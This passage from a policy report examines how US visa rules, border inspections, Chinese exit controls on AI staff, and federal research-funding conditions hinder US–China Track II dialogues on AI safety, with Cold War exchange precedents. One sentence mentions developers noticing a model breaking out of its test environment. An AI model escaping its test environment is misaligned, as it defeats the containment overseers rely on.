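The proclamation may now cover more people from China's leading AI companies. On 10 June 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that it will not do business with. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* notes that the list names Alibaba and Baidu as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with China's industry ministry. Alibaba has sued to get off the list.

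The title of the firm's article is a prediction, and the State Department has announced no such rule. The prediction is plausible because the Pentagon uses almost the same category as the proclamation, and consular officers have little other public information to rely on. If it is right, a doctoral applicant who once worked at Baidu could lose a place at an American university. The proclamation would still not cover an Alibaba engineer coming to a two-day meeting on a B-1 visa.

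### Student visas since May 2025

In late May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would begin revoking the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". More than 270,000 Chinese students were in the country in the 2023–24 school year, according to Fortune (2025). Kang's *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States* reports that the administration retreated from part of the plan under pressure from universities, industry and trade negotiators, but kept the closer scrutiny. By August President Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

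There is no public count of the Chinese students who lost visas as a result. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that the government had revoked 6,000 student visas by August 2025 and 8,000 by January 2026, but those totals cover every nationality. The figure in CNA's *Trump administration says it has revoked over 300,000 visas* (2026) covers every nationality and every type of visa.

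Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants received over a third fewer F-1 visas in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier. *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026), citing Inside Higher Ed, puts the drop for the whole of 2025 at 28 per cent. Student visas for all countries fell by 23 per cent and those for Indians by 56.6 per cent, so much of the Chinese decline probably comes from a general tightening. Since June 2025, for example, consular officers have had to examine the "entire online presence" of every student and exchange applicant, according to CUPA-HR (2025), an association of university personnel officers.

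A fall in student numbers has little immediate effect on Track II meetings, because few doctoral students attend them. It matters more over twenty years, because some students later take part in international discussions as senior researchers. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, two Tsinghua professors active in such discussions of AI safety, both earned their doctorates in the United States.

### At the border

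A visa only allows its holder to travel to an American airport and ask to come in. A Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officer may question the traveller at length and search their phone or laptop before deciding whether to admit them. If the visa is revoked on the spot, the traveller no longer has a valid document, and the officer can order their removal without a hearing, which normally bars them from returning for five years.

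In April 2026, according to an alert China's foreign ministry issued on the 16th, border officers in Seattle turned away about 20 Chinese scholars who had valid visas and were on their way to academic meetings. NTD's *20 Chinese Scholars Denied US Entry at Seattle Airport* (2026) could not establish the reason, and CBP did not answer the broadcaster's questions. The scholars' fields and visa classes aren't public, and nothing shows that any of them worked on AI. Caixin's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026) mentions West Coast conferences that season on integrated circuits, science teaching and cancer research, but does not identify which of them the scholars meant to attend.

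The case still matters for AI meetings because travellers to a conference would normally hold B-1 visas, which the proclamation does not restrict. Earlier reported cases mostly involved people with longer-term ties to American institutions. NTD, citing the journal *Science*, reported that officers had turned back more than a dozen Chinese doctoral students since late 2023 as they returned from visits home, including one from Yale whom they held for eight hours. Officers have also acted against students outside sensitive technology fields. In September 2025 they deported a philosophy student from Houston after finding group chats on his phone linked to a Chinese students' association.

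A refusal at the airport is worse for the organiser of a small dialogue than one at the consulate, because it comes too late to find a replacement and colleagues who hear of it may decline the next invitation.

### China's controls on departure

Chinese controls on AI researchers' travel began as advice. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, were telling leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal technical information or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. There was no formal ban, but the Journal reported that those who did go had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had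 met.

The same month, staff at DeepSeek began handing in their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes this as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, with little difference between the two. The stated reason was that their work could give them access to state or commercial secrets.

In late May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader rule requiring people in "advanced AI work" at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that Beijing had long held the passports of academics and managers at state-owned companies, but extending controls to private business was new. The rule covers founders, researchers and executives. According to Information Age, officials select people based on how important their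 work is to the country, not on seniority alone. Beijing also stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while it examined the firm's sale to Meta.

Bloomberg's information about the rule came entirely from unnamed sources, who could not say how many researchers it covers. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not comment. The Next Web gives no source for its figure of "several thousand". In September Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips, and that officials plan to lengthen the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) gives a summary. The reports are consistent with one another, but they come largely from one news agency's contacts.

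China has also published a separate, formal rule. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4 of the State Council's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving the country for breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for the ban. Officials must give the person written reasons unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

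This regulation can't be the legal basis for the approval rule that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed it for companies, conclude that it creates no general system of exit permission and that nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. They also distinguish a legal exit ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's custody of passports, which is an internal matter. An engineer whose employer holds their passport may still be unable to travel abroad, even without a legal exit ban.

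Researchers who do travel could be barred from leaving China again after they return, for example if they break the export rules by saying too much in Singapore. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the regulation gives Beijing a "wide remit" and that outsiders will learn how officials use it only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

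### The Cold War rules

The US Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 barred members of communist parties and affiliated organisations, so many Soviet scientists needed a waiver to enter the United States. The act also required fingerprints from visitors without official status, which Soviet citizens refused to give because they associated fingerprinting with criminals. Congress allowed officials to waive the fingerprinting requirement in 1957, a few months before the two governments signed their exchange agreement.

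Under the exchanges, Moscow nominated each scholar along with a research topic and a proposed host, and American agencies reviewed all three before the visit. In the later years, an intelligence committee known as COMEX advised the State Department on what each visitor might learn. The department could refuse the nominee or impose conditions, such as a ban on visiting factories. In the early 1980s, it asked Stanford to limit what Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist, could see, but the university declined to enforce the limits. The department could also refuse visas for short meetings. In February 1980, it refused them to Soviet scientists who had planned to attend a laser fusion conference in San Diego.

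Both countries also restricted where visitors could go. The Soviet Union closed about 30 per cent of its territory to foreigners, and in January 1955 the United States replied by closing about 27 per cent of its own to Soviet citizens. A Chinese researcher admitted to the United States today can go almost anywhere. The nearest modern equivalent is a restriction on Chinese citizens working at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress passed it in 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

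A Soviet scientist needed exit permission for each trip abroad. The institute first wrote a character reference, signed by its director, its Communist Party secretary and its trade union chairman. The local party committee then considered the application and might question the applicant about politics. The KGB checked the file, and a commission on foreign travel that answered to the party's Central Committee approved or refused the trip. Families usually stayed behind, which gave the traveller a reason to come back. After returning, the traveller had to write a report. Foreign hosts often learned at the last minute that the person they had invited was "ill" and that somebody else was coming.

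Soviet authorities could refuse scientists permission to leave because they knew secrets or were considered politically unreliable. Both grounds applied to Andrei Sakharov, who first travelled to the West in 1988. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 but could not go abroad until 1965.

The United States briefly had political exit controls too. In 1952 the State Department denied the chemist Linus Pauling a passport to attend a scientific meeting in London. The Supreme Court ended such refusals in 1958, when it ruled in *Kent v. Dulles* that the Secretary of State had no authority to withhold passports because of citizens' beliefs or associations.

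### Engineers for humanists

American critics of the exchanges complained that the Soviet Union sent engineers while the United States sent humanists. This was broadly true of the university exchanges. Most Soviet participants worked in science or technology, and many were established specialists in their thirties, while most of the Americans were younger scholars of Russian history, language or literature. The critics thought the Soviet Union was getting useful technology in return for access to its archives.

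Defenders replied that the Americans had chosen their own subjects. Historians of Russia had to go there for their research, while physicists had little reason to spend a year in a worse-equipped laboratory. The exchanges also trained many of the specialists the US government relied on to understand the Soviet Union, and the government could refuse any nominee whose topic worried it. Defenders could also cite the Corson panel's findings on leaks.

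The first Soviet students at Columbia University, in 1958, included Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, and Alexander Yakovlev, who became the chief architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. No screening committee could have predicted what Yakovlev would do thirty years later, so the risks of an exchange are easier to argue at the time than its benefits.

The imbalance in student numbers is far larger now. In 2024 the American ambassador in Beijing said that fewer than 900 Americans were studying in China, while more than 270,000 Chinese students were in the United States. Many of the Chinese students pay their own way and stay to work, which Soviet visitors could not do, so the United States also gains engineers. The complaint about imbalance always applied less to the academies' exchanges, because scientists travelled in both directions, and arms control proposals depended more on those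 contacts than on graduate students.

### Who is stopped

| Control | People it mainly affects | Effect on a two-day meeting in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that Washington links to the Chinese military | None for a B-1 visitor |
| Visas Mantis | Scientists in sensitive fields | Delay, sometimes past the date of the meeting |
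| Border inspection | Anyone whom an officer doubts | Refusal on arrival |
| Chinese approval for AI staff (from anonymous sources) | Founders, researchers and executives whose work Beijing considers important | Permission needed |
| US screening of Soviet nominees | Scientists with sensitive topics or military ties | Refusal or conditions |
| Soviet exit permission | Everyone, with most refusals for secret work or doubtful politics | Permission needed |

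Soviet controls selected authorised speakers, but they also excluded people with essential knowledge, as today's rules arguably do. Nobody travelled from Moscow to a Pugwash conference without approval. Yuli Khariton, who ran the main Soviet weapons laboratory for decades, took no part in these meetings, and the state kept even his job secret.

The Soviet government could still send weapons scientists abroad when it chose to. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, lectured on fusion at Britain's Harwell laboratory in 1956. The commission that kept Sakharov from traveling allowed his former supervisor, Igor Tamm, to go to Geneva in 1958 for official talks on detecting nuclear tests and to attend Pugwash. Tamm had led the group of theorists in which Sakharov worked on the hydrogen bomb.

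Like the Soviet rule, China's reported rule requires approval to travel, so officials could let a DeepSeek researcher attend a dialogue on incident reporting if they thought it useful. Their approval might even give the researcher's statements more weight. Whether the rule keeps the best-informed people out of such dialogues depends on how often officials refuse and how many researchers stop asking, and neither figure is public. The few known cases suggest caution. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, before the reported approval rule.

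The American rules fit the contrast less well because they sort people by affiliation rather than by what they know. The proclamation can bar a Beihang graduate who works on image compression from a doctoral programme without affecting the founder of a leading AI company who studied at a university with no military ties. The Pentagon list could make the two tests overlap more. An Alibaba researcher may now need Beijing's permission to leave and, for a long research visit, may also be refused entry under the proclamation.

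University professors can still attend short meetings fairly often, though they face a risk at the border. Engineers at companies are likely to be the largest loss, because they know how quickly a developer notices that a model has broken out of its test environment. Soviet experts with comparable knowledge also needed permission, but they worked for the government that decided whether to send them, so officials in one chain of command could weigh the value of the talks against the risk of a leak. A Chinese official who approves a private engineer's trip takes the blame for any leak but gets little credit if the talks produce a good reporting form. The State Department and the Soviet authorities also bargained over nominees under a reciprocal agreement, which gave each a reason to limit its refusals, but no such agreement covers AI researchers.

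### Meeting elsewhere or online

Meeting in a third country avoids American visas and border officers, but participants may still need their own government's permission to leave. The first five Pugwash conferences, from 1957 to 1959, all took place in Canada or Austria, and the Soviet participants needed exit permission for each one. China's 2025 advice concerned only the United States, so moving a meeting to Singapore avoided it. The approval rule reported in 2026 applies to foreign travel generally, so moving the meeting no longer helps the people on the list.

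Third countries also have visa rules, which kept some Chinese researchers from attending IJCAI in Germany. Singapore is easier to enter because it has admitted Chinese citizens without a visa for up to 30 days since February 2024. It is probably the best choice for a professor who is free to leave China but might be turned back in Seattle.

When a meeting is held in China, as the Track II group on the digital economy's was, Chinese participants need neither a foreign visa nor permission to leave. But the Americans need Chinese visas, and under Article 5 of the new regulation, officials must keep out foreigners on Beijing's countermeasures lists. Americans may also worry about getting home. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan in June 2026. Beijing says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. Chong cited his case as evidence that China might stop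 a wide range of people from leaving.

Video calls need no visa or exit permission. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued by video while the pandemic kept China's borders closed. In a Cold War precedent from November 1983, scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the climatic effects of nuclear war by satellite link. The event was public, and the participants spoke with that audience in mind.

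Export controls apply to calls as well as to conversations in person. Song and Guan advise Chinese firms to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or a spoken conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Two engineers who already trust each other could revise the severity scale on the incident form on a call in an afternoon. But participants must assume that somebody is recording, and an engineer is much less likely to admit on a recorded call that her company would miss the 24-hour deadline.

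## Research funding and pressure from Congress

The federal government funds more than half of the research at American universities and can attach conditions to that money. The conditions restrict spending rather than speech, but they may still lead an American professor to turn down a meeting with Chinese colleagues, even if she needs no visa and has nothing export-controlled to share.

### From a grant term to a declined invitation

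Suppose the professor studies how to test AI models and holds a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The two engineers invite her to their next meeting in Singapore to comment on the incident form, and a private foundation offers to pay for the trip.

A researcher's grant is legally an agreement between the funding agency and her university, so the university is responsible for any breach. Its compliance office turns the grant's conditions into forms. Before travelling to a meeting with Chinese participants, she uses these forms to register the trip, name the people she will meet and declare any foreign support. An officer checks the Chinese participants' employers against the government's lists. If a participant teaches at a listed university, the officer may call a lawyer, who will ask whether the trip can be kept completely separate from the grant.

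Nobody has forbidden the professor to go. But the officer is responsible for hundreds of grants and gets no credit if the incident form turns out well, and the professor has a renewal application due in the spring. She tells the organisers in writing that she is busy that week, and they never learn why she declined.

Universities have reason to be cautious. Starting in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties, mostly to China. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists and 103 of them had lost their jobs. NIH could put pressure on universities without prosecuting anyone because they risked losing its funding.

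### The Wolf Amendment

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote both agencies' budgets, and Congress has renewed his amendment every year since. NASA also applies the restriction to its grant holders and treats Chinese universities as Chinese-owned companies.

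The amendment doesn't apply to multilateral projects or to Chinese citizens who work at American universities. The agencies can also carry out an otherwise prohibited activity if they consult the FBI and then certify to Congress in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

Within weeks of the ban, in May 2011, OSTP spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials, including a dialogue on innovation policy. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that this broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. No court has settled the matter. The dispute matters for AI because OSTP is one of the few offices in Washington with both technical staff and direct access to the president. Its officials can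 read an American's memorandum about the incident form, but meeting with the form's Chinese co-author would reopen the 2011 dispute.

In 2013 NASA applied the amendment more strictly than Wolf intended. Its Ames centre in California turned away Chinese applicants to a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers said they would boycott the event. Wolf wrote to NASA that the amendment did not cover individuals at such a conference, and the agency reconsidered the applications. NeurIPS made a similar mistake with the sanctions lists in 2026.

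The certification route occasionally works. NASA used it in late 2023 to let scientists it funds apply to study rocks from China's Chang'e-5 moon mission, and in 2025 China's space agency agreed to lend samples to Brown and Stony Brook universities. But those samples were unusually valuable. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, cites an analysis that found the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects, however useful.

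### The Defense Department's list

The Defense Department's conditions depend on the foreign partner's institution. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act requires the department to publish an annual list of foreign institutions that it has confirmed as engaging in problematic activity, such as running talent recruitment programmes. AAU and APLU (2025), two associations of research universities, explain in a letter to Congress that programme managers use the list and a decision matrix to determine when a proposal needs closer review or changes to reduce the risk.

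Congress has since added a limit on funding, which AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes as restricting money for anyone who receives support from a listed institution. McKenzie (2025), in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*, describes it more mildly, as discouraging grants for fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. The defence act for fiscal 2026 extended the limit for a year and kept the department's power to waive it case by case.

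In August 2026 the department moved from reviewing individual projects to reviewing whole universities. It gave 30 of them two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end problematic ones, or risk losing funding. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), an Associated Press story, names Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins among them, citing an unnamed official. It also quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, promising "zero tolerance" for partnerships that compromise national security. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*, the review concerned suspected ties to 130 institutes, including civilian universities.

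Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that institutions were cutting ties by October. Such an order affects even people who have never taken Pentagon money. For example, a computer scientist with only a foundation grant may lose a partner in Harbin because engineers at the same institution build radar for the Air Force.

### The proposed grants rule

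On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed revised rules for all agencies' awards that would extend the idea behind the Wolf Amendment to every federal grant. Under section 200.220, grant recipients could not spend federal money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" involving covered countries or entities (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework*, 2026).

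Covered countries include China, as a "foreign adversary", along with "countries of particular concern" and countries under certain national security restrictions. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official whom Zhang interviewed, thinks the last category could include allies, because the United States placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries in early 2025. Covered entities include any that a covered country owns or controls, and any with ties to its military or intelligence services. All of China's leading universities would qualify through state ownership or control alone.

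The draft rule doesn't define "collaboration" or "activity". In its guide for commenters, *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray asks whether the words include co-authorship, conference attendance or informal scholarly exchange. The firm also objects that existing projects would get no transition period.

Section 200.220 of the proposed rule departs most from the Wolf Amendment by covering "multilateral" work. The amendment lets an American with a NASA grant work in a group of ten countries that includes China, but under section 200.220 a single Chinese member could oblige the American to leave. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, made this point in its comment to OMB and added that partners in large physics collaborations were unlikely to agree to expel their Chinese members to keep the Americans. AI has similar groups.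 About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review published in January 2025. Under the proposed rule, an American academic would have needed an exception to charge her hours on such a report to a federal grant.

According to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), the rule makes an exception if a statute expressly authorises the activity, or if the agency determines that it poses no national security risk and is in the national interest. Zhang reports that a political appointee would make that determination. "No risk" is a demanding standard for any meeting with Chinese AI experts. Donovan expects universities to limit their foreign involvement and seek approval only when they must.

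Private money wouldn't fully solve the professor's problem. The law firm Dorsey notes that the prohibition also covers travel, technical assistance and "allocable indirect costs". Indirect costs are the share of a grant that pays for a university's buildings, computers and administrators. If she prepares for Singapore in her university office, she may be using space partly paid for by federal overhead. Ropes & Gray concludes that the rule could prohibit even a collaboration that receives no direct federal funding. A careful university could probably avoid this by keeping separate accounts, but refusing to allow the collaboration might cost it less.

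Stand Up for Science also argues that the rule would "disqualify" federally funded work from the fundamental research exclusion. The argument is plausible, because researchers who accept limits on foreign participation can lose the exclusion. But section 200.220 restricts how a university spends money. It doesn't stop a Chinese student from joining the laboratory or let the government veto publication. NASA's grant holders have worked under the Wolf Amendment since 2011 and still treat their results as fundamental research. BIS would have to decide. If it agreed with Stand Up for Science, only unpublished results would be affected, since published papers are exempt on separate grounds.

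OMB wanted the rule in force by 1 October 2026. Scientists and charities sent in almost 165,000 comments, and Congress then passed a stopgap spending act that blocks the rule, and any "substantially similar" one, until 11 December. The Senate approved the act by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 2 September.

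In early December 2026 the rule is therefore still a blocked proposal, and the block expires within days. On 18 November *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026), an appeal from an association of biologists, urged scientists to lobby for an extension. Another appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the proposed spending bills contains blocking language. If the block lapses, the rule will not take effect the same day. OMB must first publish a final version, and its director, Russell Vought, has said he will not implement it before 1 January, according to *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026). OMB's staff can apparently keep preparing the text in the meantime. NSF has proposed its own grant rules, and it is unclear whether the block covers them.

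### The bills in Congress

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has tried since 2025 to write stricter funding conditions into law. The House added his SAFE Research Act to its defence bill for fiscal 2026. The act would have barred federal agencies from funding a scientist if the scientist or their research collaborators had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years (Moolenaar, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*). It exempted only ties that ended within 90 days of enactment.

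The definitions made this very broad. "Affiliation" included any research or teaching relationship. A collaborator could be anyone in China who had written a paper with the applicant in the past five years, or a former doctoral student who had returned there. An entity was hostile if it appeared on any of 12 government lists. It was also hostile if the Chinese government controlled or influenced it and its academic work materially supported military modernisation. An official could easily have put Tsinghua in that category.

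Two further terms would have affected Track II meetings more directly. The first would have required applicants to disclose five years of travel to China and of conference participation with Chinese entities. The second would have barred scientists, for five years after a grant ended, from sharing unpublished results or "expertise" related to the grant with a hostile entity without written permission from an official of at least assistant secretary rank. This would have covered material such as a draft monitoring protocol that a Track II group meant to keep private.

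The Senate's version of the defence bill had no equivalent of the SAFE Research Act, and negotiators left the Act out of the final text in December 2025. McKenzie reports that they also dropped a Senate proposal to bar universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with covered countries or foreign entities of concern.

In May 2026, Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft text has no five-year lookback. It would stop recipients from spending federal research awards on collaboration with organisations on 14 named lists or any list officials add, or with individuals associated with those organisations. Collaboration includes co-authorship, data sharing and visiting appointments, but only as part of the funded project. An agency head could waive the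 ban for research that serves a clear scientific, public health or security purpose and could not reasonably happen otherwise.

Unlike the earlier bill, this one could apply to AI companies. It covers contracts and "other transaction" awards, a flexible type of agreement under which several leading AI developers have done prototype work for the Pentagon. An engineer on such a project could not involve a listed Chinese university in it, but she could still travel to Singapore on her own time.

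In June the same ban appeared in a draft amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), exempts papers with 25 or more authors or ten or more institutions, and the use of data that anyone can download. It names no sponsor, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it before passing the defence bill on 22 July. The House did adopt an amendment, listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, requiring a report on universities that took Pentagon money and hosted a Confucius Institute, a Chinese government language centre. In October Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

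| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts | A privately paid trip to a Track II meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | In force since 2011 | Bilateral work with China by NASA, OSTP and NASA's grant holders | Allowed |
| Defense Department limit | In force with waivers | Pentagon grants to people or projects tied to listed institutions | Allowed, but support from a listed host could cost a grant |
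| Section 200.220 | Frozen until 11 December | Federal grant money, including overhead, for work with covered countries | Allowed if no overhead supports it |
| SAFE Research Act | Dropped in December 2025 | Grants to researchers with recent ties to hostile entities | Subject to disclosure, and risky if it led to joint work |
| May 2026 bill | Proposed | Award money for work with listed organisations | Allowed |

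### The committee's case and the universities' reply

The Select Committee's main evidence is a count of papers in its September 2025 report. Its investigators identified about 1,400 publications from the previous two years in which researchers with Defense Department funding had worked with Chinese partners. More than half of the papers involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee valued the American projects behind them at more than $2.5 billion. Other reports covered joint institutes and Chinese graduate students on federally funded projects.

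The committee argues that the existing rules don't work because the Pentagon was paying for research alongside institutions that develop weapons for its main rival. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), Moolenaar credits the Trump administration with "significant improvements" and presents his bill as a way to make its measures law, which would make them harder for a later president to undo.

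The count of joint papers shows that contact was extensive and that much of it involved partners with military ties, but not what China gained. Anyone can read the papers, so any harm would have to come from what a partner learned while doing the work, which a list of papers can't measure. The $2.5 billion is the value of whole projects, and the joint work may have been a small part of them. Still, the committee doesn't need to prove a leak to ask why American taxpayers should help train a Chinese missile laboratory's staff, and the universities have no very good answer for the worst cases.

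In their letter of October 2025, AAU and APLU accepted that the government should prohibit some collaborations, but objected that the SAFE Research Act was too broad. They said it would in effect force universities to end all engagement with many foreign institutions, including language programmes and professional conferences. It would also have punished scientists for papers that broke no rule when they wrote them. They argued that project-by-project risk reviews were working, and that Americans learn from joint research where China is ahead. They quoted the Defense Department's guidance of August 2025, which states that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh" any security gained by controlling it.

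The Asian American Scholar Forum, a civil rights group, said that vague rules would fall hardest on scientists of Chinese descent. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) also reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the proposed ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions Congress had written into law in 2022.

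The SAFE Research Act failed in 2025, but the committee can get universities to end Chinese partnerships without legislation. Georgia Tech and Berkeley announced in 2024 that they were leaving joint institutes in China that the committee had been investigating. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025, about ten weeks after Moolenaar asked it to in a letter.

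### Pauling and Pugwash

Cold War legislators targeted individual scientists over their politics. The State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952. He also lost research grants from the Public Health Service in the early 1950s because officials doubted his loyalty, although his work was unclassified. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against such loyalty tests in 1956, and the government largely gave them up for unclassified research.

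In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, called him to testify in June 1960. Its acting chairman, Thomas Dodd, suspected that communists had organised the petition and demanded to know who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling pointed out that the signatures were public but refused to name his helpers, because he thought the subcommittee would harass them. He refused again in October. The senators could have sought his prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carried a possible prison sentence, but did not.

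The subcommittee then turned to the Pugwash conferences, in which Pauling had taken part. In a study published in 1961, its staff alleged that the Soviet participants represented their government while the Westerners represented only themselves, and that Moscow was using the meetings for propaganda and to influence scientists who advised Western governments. The staff also searched American participants' records for links to supposed communist fronts and attacked Cyrus Eaton, the pro-Soviet industrialist who had paid for the first conference.

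Much of the first allegation was true. Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to attend, and they reported back to it. The staff saw these government ties as a danger, but the American organisers went because of them, since they wanted to meet people whom Soviet officials would listen to.

In September 1961, months after the study appeared, Pugwash held its first two conferences in the United States, both in Stowe, Vermont, and Soviet scientists attended each. Congress had little power over the Pugwash meetings because private donors paid for them. The executive branch was also interested in the meetings. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow had attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, and within weeks both were working in President Kennedy's White House.

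Scientists who deal with China today have less protection of this kind. The Select Committee has not called American AI researchers to account for their political beliefs, which is an improvement on 1960. But it works through universities that depend on federal money, and it is pressing an administration that already agrees with it. Pauling could defy a subcommittee and keep his laboratory at Caltech, though with some difficulty, whereas a compliance office that defied the Pentagon's August order would have put hundreds of colleagues' grants at risk.

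### Measuring the chilling effect

Researchers have tried to measure how much contact this pressure prevents, mostly by studying the period of NIH's inquiries and the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

In 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed almost 2,000 scientists at leading American universities. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. In 2023 Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying. Worried people are more likely to answer such a survey,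 so the true shares may be lower, and many of those who had thought about leaving may stay. The first survey is more persuasive because it also included scientists who were not of Chinese descent.

Publication records show smaller effects, but they reflect what scientists did rather than what they said they felt. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with partners in China before 2018 with similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After NIH's inquiries began, the work of those with partners in China did worse, especially when judged by citations. General trends in science can't easily explain the difference, because both groups were studied over the same years. Robert Flynn and colleagues used a similar method in a 2024 working paper and found that the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent.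 They also found that between 2016 and 2019 Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme. Scientists in China cited American work less, but American citation of Chinese work did not change.

An effect of a few per cent on output is modest, but fear could still be widespread, since a frightened scientist may drop one partner and carry on working. None of these studies isolates AI or separates the effect of funding conditions from that of prosecutions and visa rules, which changed in the same years. They all predate the Pentagon's order and the proposed grants rule, which put pressure on whole universities, so they may understate the current effect.

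### Federal laboratories and private dialogues

No comparable study counts the people who decline invitations to Track II meetings. The funding rules probably hinder these meetings less than joint laboratory research, because foundations can pay for flights, hotels and interpreters, and retired officials and think tank staff often have no federal grant to lose. Engineers at AI companies mostly have no such grant either, though their employers have other reasons for caution. A private dialogue could probably continue if section 200.220 were adopted as proposed.

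It would have more trouble replacing its professors. The academics best able to judge a technical proposal tend to run large laboratories on federal money, so even those who are free to attend as private citizens may be unwilling to risk it. An organiser can instead invite people without grants, but they will often know less about the subject.

The amount of laboratory work a proposal requires also matters. Two engineers can write an incident form in a hotel with a foundation's money, but a standard for measuring dangerous capabilities requires laboratories in both countries to run the same tests on the same models and find out why their scores disagree. That takes months of staff time and computing, which an American university would normally charge to a grant. A private funder could cover the work if it was willing to spend far more than a conference costs, but under the August order the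 university might still refuse to sign the agreement with its Chinese partner.

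## Investment rules and contact between companies

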